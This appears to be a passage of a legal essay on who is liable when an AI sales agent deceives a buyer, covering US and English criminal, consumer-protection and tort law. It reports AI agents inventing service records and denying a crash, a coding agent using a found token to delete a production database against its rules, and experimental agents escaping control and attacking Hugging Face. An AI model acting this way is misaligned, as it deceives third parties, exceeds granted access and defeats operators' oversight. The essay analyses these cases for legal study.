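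Mondaq gives the example of a small trading firm that programs an agent to obey securities law. Unknown to the firm, the agent has learned from a copy of the federal code that predates the 2010 ban on *spoofing*, placing orders to move the price while intending to cancel them. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it on a large scale. The firm could keep the profits, yet nobody there knowingly broke the law.

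Prosecutors may then turn to the person closest to the machine, as they did when they charged the backup driver after the fatal self-driving car crash in Arizona. Mukherjee and Chang note that those prosecutors had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". At a dealership, the closest person might be a clerk who uploaded the photographs and switched the agent on. An honest clerk would be safer than the driver was, because wire fraud requires intent and negligent homicide, the charge against the driver, doesn't.

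### Adding up what employees know

Suppose a mechanic at the dealership knows about the crash, and a clerk who has never seen the repair files reads the message denying it. Neither knows the message is false. Under the *collective knowledge* doctrine, a court can combine what they know and find that the dealer knew the message was false.

The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough presented several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the remaining parts, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit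 approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide work into small components and shouldn't escape liability because no single employee knew everything.

To convict the bank, the jurors also had to find that it broke the law wilfully. The judge told them they could find this if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or if the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was a good customer.

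Nyquist and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that defends companies, conclude that the conviction seemingly rested on Murphy's intent, and so on the ordinary rule for employees. That reading may be slightly too favourable to companies. The jury had acquitted Murphy of the charges against her, and the First Circuit also said that the jury could have found flagrant indifference in the staff's failure to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. But the bank had a specific legal duty to file reports, and courts often treat indifference to such a duty as wilful. Wire fraud requires a scheme to deceive someone, and a company can be indifferent to its customers without scheming to deceive anyone.

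Courts have generally refused to add up intent in the same way. A federal court in Pennsylvania accepted collective knowledge in 1990 but observed that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly". In a 2010 civil case about false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an attempt to prove a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by different officials. What the mechanic and the clerk each know can be combined, but neither has a dishonest purpose. If a court found intent anyway, it would be easier to convict a company than a person of the same crime.

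The prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, briefly seemed to support the idea that a company could act wilfully through all its employees together, even if no single employee did. Prosecutors had put this idea to the grand jury, and in 2015 a judge refused to dismiss charges. But the trial jurors were instructed that they could find that the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had.

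The doctrine is even weaker against the resale app because it is based on what employees know, and no employee there knew about the woman's crash. The only record of the crash that the app could access was in her email, which the agent had read. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a company knows whatever its software has processed before arguing about intent.

Companies can't safely exploit this by deliberately keeping their staff ignorant. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* explains that the original rule had an obvious loophole, because managers could divide employees into units so that none of them understood the crime. According to Nyquist and colleagues, courts are reluctant to let companies shield themselves by deliberately separating information. If a dealer gave its agent the repair records and then barred its staff from reading the messages because it feared what they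 would find, it would invite the argument that it had done this. The manager who imposed the ban might well have a guilty mind too.

Current federal policy makes a charge against an honest dealer even less likely. In December 2025 the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, and Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company criminally only when they can also charge an individual. Galeotti accepted there could be exceptions.

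### Treating the software as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, has proposed several ways to close this gap. In an early paper he drew on a philosophical theory that a mind can extend into the tools that help it think, such as a notebook or a calculator. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* summarises his proposal that the law should sometimes treat companies as if they "know" information on their servers and "intend" the decisions of their automated systems. Under that rule, the law would treat the resale app as knowing about the invoice.

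Diamantis's later proposal stays closer to existing law. Companies answer for employees because they control what employees do and benefit from it, and Diamantis argues in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that both reasons apply equally to companies' algorithms. Under the test he proposes in *Employed Algorithms* (2022), an algorithm counts as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for civil or criminal harm the algorithm causes, just as it would be for harm caused by a human employee.

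The dealer easily meets this test. The app probably does too, because it wrote the standing instructions and takes a commission on every sale. The laboratory benefits from the fees it charges for the model, but whether it has substantial control depends on whether training the model counts as control, or only controlling the agent while it works. The test doesn't apply to the woman because she isn't a company.

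But calling the agent an employee doesn't settle what it intended. A human salesman's employer is guilty only because the salesman meant to deceive. A court would have to decide whether the agent's records show the equivalent of an intent to defraud, and a jury would have to be sure of it beyond a reasonable doubt. Under the US Constitution, only Congress can define federal crimes, so judges can't create new ones, though they can extend civil liability by analogy much more freely. The proposal is therefore more useful to the buyer than to a prosecutor, unless Congress adopts it.

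Diamantis doesn't claim to have solved the problem. His later essay, *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), sets out criteria for a good rule, including whether lawmakers could realistically adopt it, and finds that most available models don't meet them.

Brady, in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, objects that AI doesn't fit the role of a rogue employee well. A salesman may want things that his employer doesn't, but in Brady's view an AI system only extends the company's design and pursues the goals the company gave it. Brady would treat AI as part of the corporate collective, so that a court could add what the system processed to what the employees knew.

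This argument is most persuasive for the kind of system Brady has in mind, a closed one that a company builds for its own use. The dealer designed almost nothing and only supplied a goal and some records to a model that the laboratory had trained. Agents also depart from companies' instructions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Despite explicit safety rules, a coding agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database. A more serious objection is that Brady's proposal relies on collective knowledge, which courts have accepted as a way to show that a company knew certain facts but have resisted as a way to show intent.

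### Senior managers and failure to prevent fraud in England

English law has traditionally made companies harder to convict. Krook explains that a company has a guilty mind only if someone who represents its "controlling mind and will" has one, which in practice limits the test to a few directors and senior managers. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), the supermarket chain escaped conviction for charging more for washing powder than its posters advertised. The branch manager had failed to check the shelves, but the House of Lords considered him too junior to count as the company.

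Parliament widened the rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since December 2023, a company has been guilty of fraud if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities. The product manager of an app with a single product might qualify. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, contained a clause extending this rule to all crimes, but the 2023 act already covered fraud. Both versions still require a human senior manager to have committed the crime.

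The same act created the offence of *failure to prevent fraud*, in force since 1 September 2025. It applies to organisations that meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. Such an organisation is guilty if a person associated with it commits fraud, intending to benefit the organisation or customers whom that person serves on its behalf. The organisation can be guilty even if nobody senior knew of the fraud, and the court can impose an unlimited fine. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

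Associated persons include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for or on behalf of the organisation. An AI agent performs services for the dealer in the everyday sense, but it isn't a legal person, and the examples in the Home Office's November 2024 guidance are people and organisations. Even if a court interpreted "person" to include software, the prosecutor would have to prove that the software had committed the underlying fraud, which requires dishonesty. The Fraud Act 2006 deals with machines only as recipients of false statements. A person who submits a false statement to an automated system can be guilty of fraud even if no human reads it.

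A chain of dealerships with 300 salesmen needs procedures to stop them from lying to customers. If it replaced them all with an AI agent, it would still need procedures for its remaining staff, but, oddly, a lie that only the agent told couldn't make the chain guilty of this offence.

An employee could still have committed the fraud that the prosecution needs. Under the 2006 act, a statement is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, *or might be*. A product manager who had read several complaints about invented service records would know that the next record might be invented too. The prosecutor would have to prove that the manager made the statements through the agent and acted dishonestly. A large enough company would then need to show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Under the guidance, these should include a risk assessment, staff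 training and regular monitoring. A company that had never read a sample of its agent's messages would struggle to meet that standard.

According to the guidance, someone who provides services *to* an organisation, such as an outside accountant, isn't providing them on its behalf. A laboratory that merely supplies a model for the app would probably be treated the same way, so the company behind the app wouldn't be liable for fraud by the laboratory's staff.

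### Credit for compliance programmes

American federal law has no general defence for companies that had reasonable procedures to prevent the crime. In *United States v Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to take business away from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local tourism fund. The threat broke antitrust law and went against his employer's instructions, but the Ninth Circuit still upheld the company's conviction. A dealer can likewise be guilty of its salesman's fraud even if it had a rule against lying.

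A good compliance programme matters when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. The Justice Department's manual tells them to consider the programme at the time of both the offence and the charging decision, so a company gets some credit for improvements it makes after discovering a problem. The criminal division's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* asks whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Since a revision in September 2024, it has also asked how companies control the risks of AI, including whether they monitor and test it and what standard of human decision-making they compare it with.

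Under a policy it revised in May 2025, the criminal division will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports its own crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the crime. If a company is convicted, an effective compliance programme can reduce its fine under the federal sentencing guidelines.

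For an AI agent, prosecutors would presumably want to see tests using cars with defects the company already knew about, samples of real messages, and records of how staff responded to the failures they found. Such a programme can also produce the missing evidence of what people at the company knew. An employee who runs 50 test sales and finds two false accident histories now knows that the agent deceives buyers. A prosecutor has a good reason not to charge the dealer if it then withdraws or repairs the agent. But if a manager reads the results and keeps the agent running because sales are up, the prosecutor may have found someone with an intent to defraud.

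### Deceptive practices without intent

Consumer protection law avoids most of these difficulties. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. Under the policy statement the Federal Trade Commission has followed since 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or knew the statement was false. The dealer's denial of the crash would fit this definition whether it came from a salesman, a printed sign or an AI agent.

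Without proof of fault, the FTC can stop a practice more easily than it can get money for it. In *AMG Capital Management v FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual way of getting consumers repaid. The agency can still seek repayment after obtaining a final order against a company, but only if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can also seek repayment when a company breaks one of its formal rules, such as the Used Car Rule, which makes it deceptive for a dealer to misrepresent a car's mechanical condition. That rule could apply if the AI agent's invented service record described repairs that never took place. To get civil penalties under such a rule, the FTC must still prove actual knowledge, or circumstances from which a court can fairly infer it.

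States have their own consumer laws, and some allow penalties more readily. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under that law, "fraudulent" means likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to prove the usual elements of fraud. Florida's statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, but "wilful" includes cases where the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

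These laws generally cover trade, not private sales. In *Lantner v Carson* (1978), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the state's consumer statute didn't apply to a couple who had sold their own home. For the same reason, it probably wouldn't apply to the woman selling her only car.

### Ferguson on "rogue" agents

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has said he doesn't want companies to blame their software. Brinsa reports that at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Ferguson said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that if a person tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of control, the audit trails later showed it had done what it was told.

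This isn't always true, as the PocketOS incident shows, and it doesn't quite describe the car sale. The audit trail in that sale would show an agent carrying out the user's request by telling a lie nobody had asked for. Under section 5 the difference hardly matters, because the company's instructions aren't part of the test for deception. The logs would matter more in a claim for penalties, where the agency has to show what the company knew.

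Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, thinks Ferguson's insistence on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard that will require companies to keep permanent logs of who authorised each task and within what limits. Brinsa is rightly more cautious, because a chairman's remarks at a conference are neither a rule nor a court decision.

Ferguson has also opposed holding suppliers of AI tools liable for everything their customers do. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews, and Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In his view, a supplier whose product has lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it did so because the original complaint hadn't alleged that Rytr itself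 created deceptive marketing, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it had reason to know its users would break the law.

On the same day as his Rytr dissent, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay, which had made deceptive claims about what its AI could do. A supplier can therefore avoid liability for selling a tool that might deceive people and still be liable for deceptive claims about it.

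### The cases against AI laboratories

In 2026 the FTC and two states pursued the largest developers, though not over lies their agents told for users. The FTC opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates the safety of AI models. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation reportedly concerns controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. In October, the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reported that the agency also planned to question executives, and CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI.

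On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which about 700 of the company's experimental agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

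The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It seeks court orders, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the competition law. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it helps OpenAI less on foreseeability, because OpenAI could expect a problem that the whole industry has identified.

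Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint includes claims of negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and violations of the state's deceptive practices statute. The lawsuit shows that a state may combine claims that require fault with claims that don't.

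None of these matters involves an agent that deceived a buyer for an innocent user, and the allegations in the two lawsuits remain unproven. But California doesn't need to show that any agent had a guilty mind, because it blames OpenAI for the company's own public statements and decisions about testing and monitoring. A state could make much the same case against a company that released a selling agent without checking whether it lied, and then advertised it as trustworthy. The nuisance claim would be much harder to adapt, because an attack on a platform that many people use may threaten a whole community, while the car buyer's $5,000 loss affects only him.

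The Hugging Face attack also suggests why regulators prefer consumer law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with autonomous agents, Zweifel-Keegan reports. The main federal hacking law requires intent, so prosecutors face the same problem when an agent breaks into a computer without instructions as when it lies without instructions.

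### The dealer, the resale app and the laboratory

The dealer is the easiest target for a regulator, because it was selling its own car in the course of business and the false statement went to its customer in its name. The FTC or a state could act against it even if every employee was honest. It would commit a federal crime only if someone there meant to deceive buyers, or in some courts was recklessly indifferent to the truth. An English dealer would probably be too small for the offence of failure to prevent fraud, unless it belonged to a large group.

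The resale app might argue that the woman was the seller and that it, like Rytr, only supplied a tool. But Rytr's customers decided what to do with its text, whereas the app's agent both wrote the denial and sent it to the buyer. Unlike the woman, the app was also acting in the course of business. Regulators could therefore treat the false statement as the app's own deceptive practice without first deciding whether she had done anything wrong.

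The penalties could far exceed what the app gained. If its agent deceives 100 buyers, the app earns an extra $250 in commission on each sale, or $25,000 in total. If a court counted each buyer as one violation, the penalty could reach $250,000 at California's figure of $2,500 per violation, or $1 million at Florida's maximum. Courts have considerable discretion over both the count and the amount, so the actual penalties could be lower.

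The laboratory made no statement to the buyer and didn't choose how the agent would sell cars. The reasoning in Rytr would protect it unless it had reason to know that the app would use the model unlawfully. General research showing that models sometimes lie in negotiations may not be enough to establish that, but specific complaints from the app's operator about invented service records would be much stronger evidence. The laboratory's greatest legal risk comes from its own advertising. If it told customers that its model would not deceive third parties while its internal tests showed otherwise, a regulator could bring a case over that claim, which would have been made by people at the laboratory rather than by the model.

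## Suing the developer: product liability and negligence

The buyer can sue the laboratory without proving that anyone there was dishonest. In a product liability claim, he would have to show that the model was defective, and in a negligence claim, that the laboratory was careless. But judges developed both claims mainly to compensate people for injuries and damaged property, and this buyer has lost only money.

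### Is the agent a product?

Product liability covers products, which courts have traditionally understood as physical goods. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that courts have sometimes classified information-providing software as a service because it does the work of a human professional. A laboratory that runs its model on its own computers and charges an app's maker for each use could make the same argument, and could add that it never sold the app's maker anything. Herbosch nevertheless expects courts to classify AI agents as products.

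The best-known ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself, allegedly after becoming obsessed with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. The company argued that the app was software, not a tangible good. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let the product liability claim go ahead. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the court treated the app as a product only where the alleged defect arose from its design, not from ideas or expressions within it.

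The laboratory would rely on that limit, since "the car was never in an accident" is an expression. The buyer could answer that the sentence would have been true and harmless if the agent had been selling an undamaged car, and that he objects to a design that let the model write it when the repair invoice was in its records.

*Garcia* is a weak precedent. The court had to decide only whether the claims were legally sufficient, not whether they were true. The judge refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle, so no jury or appeal court will consider the case. More rulings may come from San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In April a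 federal judge let another lawsuit over ChatGPT continue, but the dispute concerned a parallel case in state court, not whether ChatGPT is a product, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

### Three kinds of defect

A false message doesn't prove that the model was defective, because every AI model makes some errors. Many courts follow section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which recognises three kinds of defect.

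| Defect | Legal test | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | False sales records that the laboratory had meant to remove from the training data |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it | Training that rewards closed deals and ignores false statements |
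| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them | Silence about tests in which the model invented documents |

The buyer's best claim would be a manufacturing defect, because the laboratory would be liable even if it had taken every possible care. Herbosch argues that flawed training data could count as such a defect. If the "product" is only the finished model, the data resembles a raw material, such as the steel in a machine. No court has yet held this. The buyer would also have to trace the lie to particular data, which might not be flawed, because a model may learn to mislead from accurate records of how people haggle.

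A model's tendency to lie looks much more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect is usually a fault in one item that the others don't share, such as a cracked bottle, but every copy of a model is the same. A claimant might still argue that a lie is a manufacturing defect because the developer has published rules against deception, so any lie departs from the intended design.

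Warnings have limited value for the buyer because they normally go to the person using the product, not to the person it harms. Herbosch notes that a maker of medical products can sometimes satisfy its duty by warning the doctor. Similarly, the laboratory might only have to warn the app's operator. The laboratory's failure to warn the operator would help the buyer if he could show that a warning would have led the operator to add checks. But a general notice that the model makes mistakes probably wouldn't excuse the laboratory, because under the Restatement a warning doesn't replace a reasonably safe design.

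### Honesty as an alternative design

Courts usually judge a design by a *risk-utility test*, which compares its dangers with its benefits and with the cost of making it safer. The buyer would propose, as a safer design, a model that refuses to deceive. It would still advertise the car and bargain over the price, but when asked about the crash it would answer truthfully or stop and ask the owner what to say.

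The buyer would first have to prove that the laboratory could have supplied such a model at the time. It helps him that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never falsified records in one of the simulations, but a later Claude model lied to its suppliers in another, so the simulations don't settle the matter. The laboratory could also argue that it can't simply transfer honesty from one model to another. The buyer's expert would do better to test both designs hundreds of times with the same crashed car and compare how often each lied about it.

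The alternative model would cost money to train, and it might also be overcautious, refusing to haggle or insisting on listing every scratch. Herbosch describes a similar problem in medical software, where a tool that misses fewer tumours may raise more false alarms. The buyer would need to measure both how many lies his proposed model would prevent and how many true statements and ordinary bargaining moves it would suppress.

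Courts often compare these costs and benefits with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss, or *B < PL*. If the agent deceives one buyer in 100 and each deceived buyer loses $5,000, *PL* is $50 per sale. A design that prevents four-fifths of those lies saves $40 per sale and is worth adopting if it costs less. Over 10,000 sales it would save $400,000, which wouldn't justify $2 million of extra training for this app alone but might if thousands of other businesses use the model to negotiate.

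The laboratory shouldn't be able to count lower sale prices as a cost of honesty, because everything the woman and the app gained from the lie came from the buyer.

A plaintiff who identifies a good alternative must also show that the original model was "not reasonably safe" without it. Herbosch thinks this may be hard to show for complex systems, partly because nobody can test every situation. A victim of a self-driving car crash might have to show that the company should have tested for that particular scenario. The car buyer has an easier task, because asking a selling agent about a known defect is one of the most obvious tests.

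Some states make it easier for claimants to prove a defect. Under a *consumer expectations test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and few consumers would expect a sales assistant to forge a service record. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), if a claimant shows that a design caused his injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The buyer would then not have to prove what an honest model would have cost.

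### A loss of money alone

A product liability claim against the developer is still likely to fail, because product liability compensates people for harm to their bodies or property. Under the *economic loss rule*, a person who has suffered only a financial loss generally can't recover it through such a claim. Herbosch notes that courts apply the rule consistently in product liability cases and sometimes in negligence cases.

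In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), defective turbines on oil tankers damaged only themselves. The companies chartering the ships sued for repair costs and lost income, but the US Supreme Court held that they couldn't recover either in tort. It reasoned that businesses can protect themselves by contract, either by negotiating a warranty or by paying less without one. That reasoning doesn't fit the car buyer very well, because he had no contract with the laboratory and probably didn't know it existed.

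Courts also worry that claims for lost money could multiply without limit. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued for lost income. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected their claims, partly because it saw no workable way to separate those who should recover from everyone else affected. The car sale raises less of this difficulty, because each lie has one obvious victim and his loss is the difference between two prices. A court could reasonably let him recover, but only as an exception to the usual rule.

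There are several established exceptions, though most of them fit the laboratory poorly:

- **Fraud.** The rule generally doesn't protect a defendant who deliberately lied to bring about a sale, but the buyer would have to prove scienter again.
- **Negligent misrepresentation.** A business that carelessly gives someone false information to rely on in a transaction may have to compensate them for lost money. The laboratory gave the buyer no information itself.
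- **A special relationship.** In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor took too long to renovate an airport restaurant. The restaurant's operator could sue for lost business without having a contract with him, because the work was meant to affect that restaurant. A laboratory training a general model doesn't have a particular car buyer in mind.

States also apply the rule differently. Florida's Supreme Court limited it to product liability cases in 2013, so a buyer there might have a better chance suing for negligence, though he would still have to show that the laboratory owed him a duty of care.

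The result changes if the lie leads to physical harm, even though the laboratory's conduct is the same. Suppose the invented service record said that a garage had replaced the brakes, and the buyer was injured when they failed a month later. He could bring an ordinary product liability claim for his injuries. He might also recover for damage to the car, because the allegedly defective product is the AI model and the car is his other property.

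### The European Union's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly defines software as a product. It replaces a directive from 1985 and will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The policy organisation interface thinks EU product liability law will probably apply to AI agents.

The directive makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so the laboratory couldn't avoid liability simply because the app's operator had assembled the agent.

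None of this helps the car buyer, because the directive compensates only for death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the defective product, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. The directive's preamble says that pure economic loss should not by itself lead to liability.

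Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with the directive. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025 to replace the country's existing act. National laws may differ on a few points, including whether a company can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But states generally can't make the directive's rules stricter or more lenient, so the buyer is unlikely to find a country whose version covers his overpayment. He would have to use other national laws on contracts, fraud or negligence.

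He has no better claim against the developer under English law. A claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also requires death, injury or damage to property, and negligence law usually excludes pure economic loss unless the defendant took responsibility for advice or a service the claimant relied on.

### Negligence and the unexpected lie

To win in negligence, the buyer must prove that the laboratory owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused his loss. According to Herbosch, software developers generally have duties to build reliable software and to explain how to use it safely. These duties resemble those a seller owes its customers, and the buyer was not the laboratory's customer. American law also recognises no general duty to avoid causing strangers financial loss, so the economic loss rule may defeat his claim before a court considers how carefully the laboratory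 trained the model.

If he gets past that obstacle, the laboratory will probably argue that it couldn't have foreseen the lie. In a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has similarly argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that developers shouldn't benefit from the unpredictability of their own products. Abungu says developers choose to build systems that are hard to explain or predict because these perform better than simpler ones. They specify a goal and a reward, and leave the system to find its own methods. Abungu concludes that if one of those methods injures someone, the developer must answer for giving the system that freedom. Some scholars disagree because they think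 an autonomous system breaks the connection between a human decision and the harm.

This argument is strongest where the developer had a real choice. Abungu mentions decision trees and rule-based systems as more transparent alternatives, but neither could negotiate with strangers by email as well as a modern AI model. A developer could reasonably say that it had no transparent model to offer for this work. Releasing a negotiating model without checking whether it lied would be harder to defend.

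Abungu would mainly change the test for duty. When deciding whether a defendant owed a duty, courts in states such as Oregon effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable, and those in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there are strong policy reasons against it. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case, which can end a claim before a jury hears it. Abungu proposes that they treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable. If a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly delayed an operation and the patient died, the family wouldn't need to show at the outset that anyone could have predicted that particular error. The developer could still argue later that it had taken reasonable care.

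The car buyer can use Abungu's reasoning but not the proposal itself, because Abungu expressly excludes purely economic losses to limit liability. For the later stages of a claim, Abungu thinks existing law works well enough, because juries don't have to find that the exact injury was foreseeable.

Herbosch reaches much the same conclusion about negligence in general. He argues that only the *category* of harm must be foreseeable, and that AI systems are well known to make errors. His argument relies partly on current systems performing narrow tasks with easily identifiable risks, and he accepts that it weakens as they become more autonomous. An agent that can read email, send messages and make payments is already less narrow than the medical tools he discusses. But the app gave this agent a narrow job, and a false statement to a buyer is an obvious risk when software sells cars. Lior (2024),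 in *Holding AI Accountable*, also thinks existing tort rules are flexible enough to handle harm from AI.

### Would more care have prevented this lie?

Even a carefully trained model may sometimes lie, so the buyer must show that better training would probably have prevented this lie. Suppose the laboratory carelessly releases a model that lies in 10 of every 1,000 sales, and reasonable care would have reduced that number to four. Six of the 10 deceived buyers lost money because of the carelessness. Each of the 10 can argue that he is more likely than not one of those six, so all 10 could win. If reasonable care would have reduced the number to only six, all 10 could lose, although the laboratory's carelessness caused four of the lies.

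Courts have dealt with this problem in medical cases, where nobody may know whether a patient would have recovered with proper treatment. Some courts award part of the damages for a lost chance of recovery. In the second example, each buyer would get 40% of $5,000, or $2,000. Herbosch notes that courts mostly confine this approach to medical malpractice. He also suggests making developers keep logs as part of their duty of care, or moving the burden of proof to them, as the European Commission proposed before withdrawing the idea.

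In a strict product liability claim, the buyer would have to show that the defect caused his loss, but not that a careless decision by the laboratory did. Against this claim or a negligence claim, the laboratory could argue that the model lied only because the app told it to get the highest price. That argument is unlikely to excuse the laboratory completely if it should have expected businesses to give a negotiating model such an ordinary instruction.

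An AI agent may still tell some lies even when its developer takes all reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, warns that negligence may not deal with the resulting harm adequately. If the best affordable training still leaves one lie in every 1,000 sales, a million sales will leave 1,000 buyers with no negligence claim against the developer, because it acted reasonably. Herbosch therefore favours strict liability for developers when the victim didn't choose to deal with an AI system, even though he thinks negligence law can handle AI. He would offset part of the cost with insurance or subsidies where the technology brings wider public benefits. Ramakrishnan instead gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main rule for developers of large general-purpose models, though he is mainly concerned with physical injury.

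### California's Assembly Bill 316

AB 316, the California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers the laboratory, the app, the dealer and the woman.

The law creates no new right to compensation. The buyer must still prove every element of his claim, and the economic loss rule still applies. Defendants can dispute causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence of the comparative fault of other people or companies. The state senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences would survive, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

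The difference between a forbidden argument and a permitted one can be small. The laboratory can't argue that it isn't responsible because the model decided to lie, but it can argue that it tested the model on 5,000 sales, found no lies and had no reason to expect one. It can also blame the app for giving the model an inbox full of private documents and telling it to get the highest price. The law doesn't seem to stop anyone from denying scienter either, because a manager who says "I didn't know the message was false" is not arguing that the software acted autonomously.

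AB 316 matters most where a company would otherwise argue that the model's choice was an independent event that ended the company's responsibility. A court can no longer accept that argument and must look at what the people involved did. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow, which seems right.

### The private suit against OpenAI

A court may soon have to interpret AB 316. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and that AB 316 prevents it from blaming the agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

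Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, has not sued. LASST therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show a loss of its own, an obstacle unrelated to AI. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in a 2023 case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna. OpenAI could still argue that such briefings are part of LASST's normal work.

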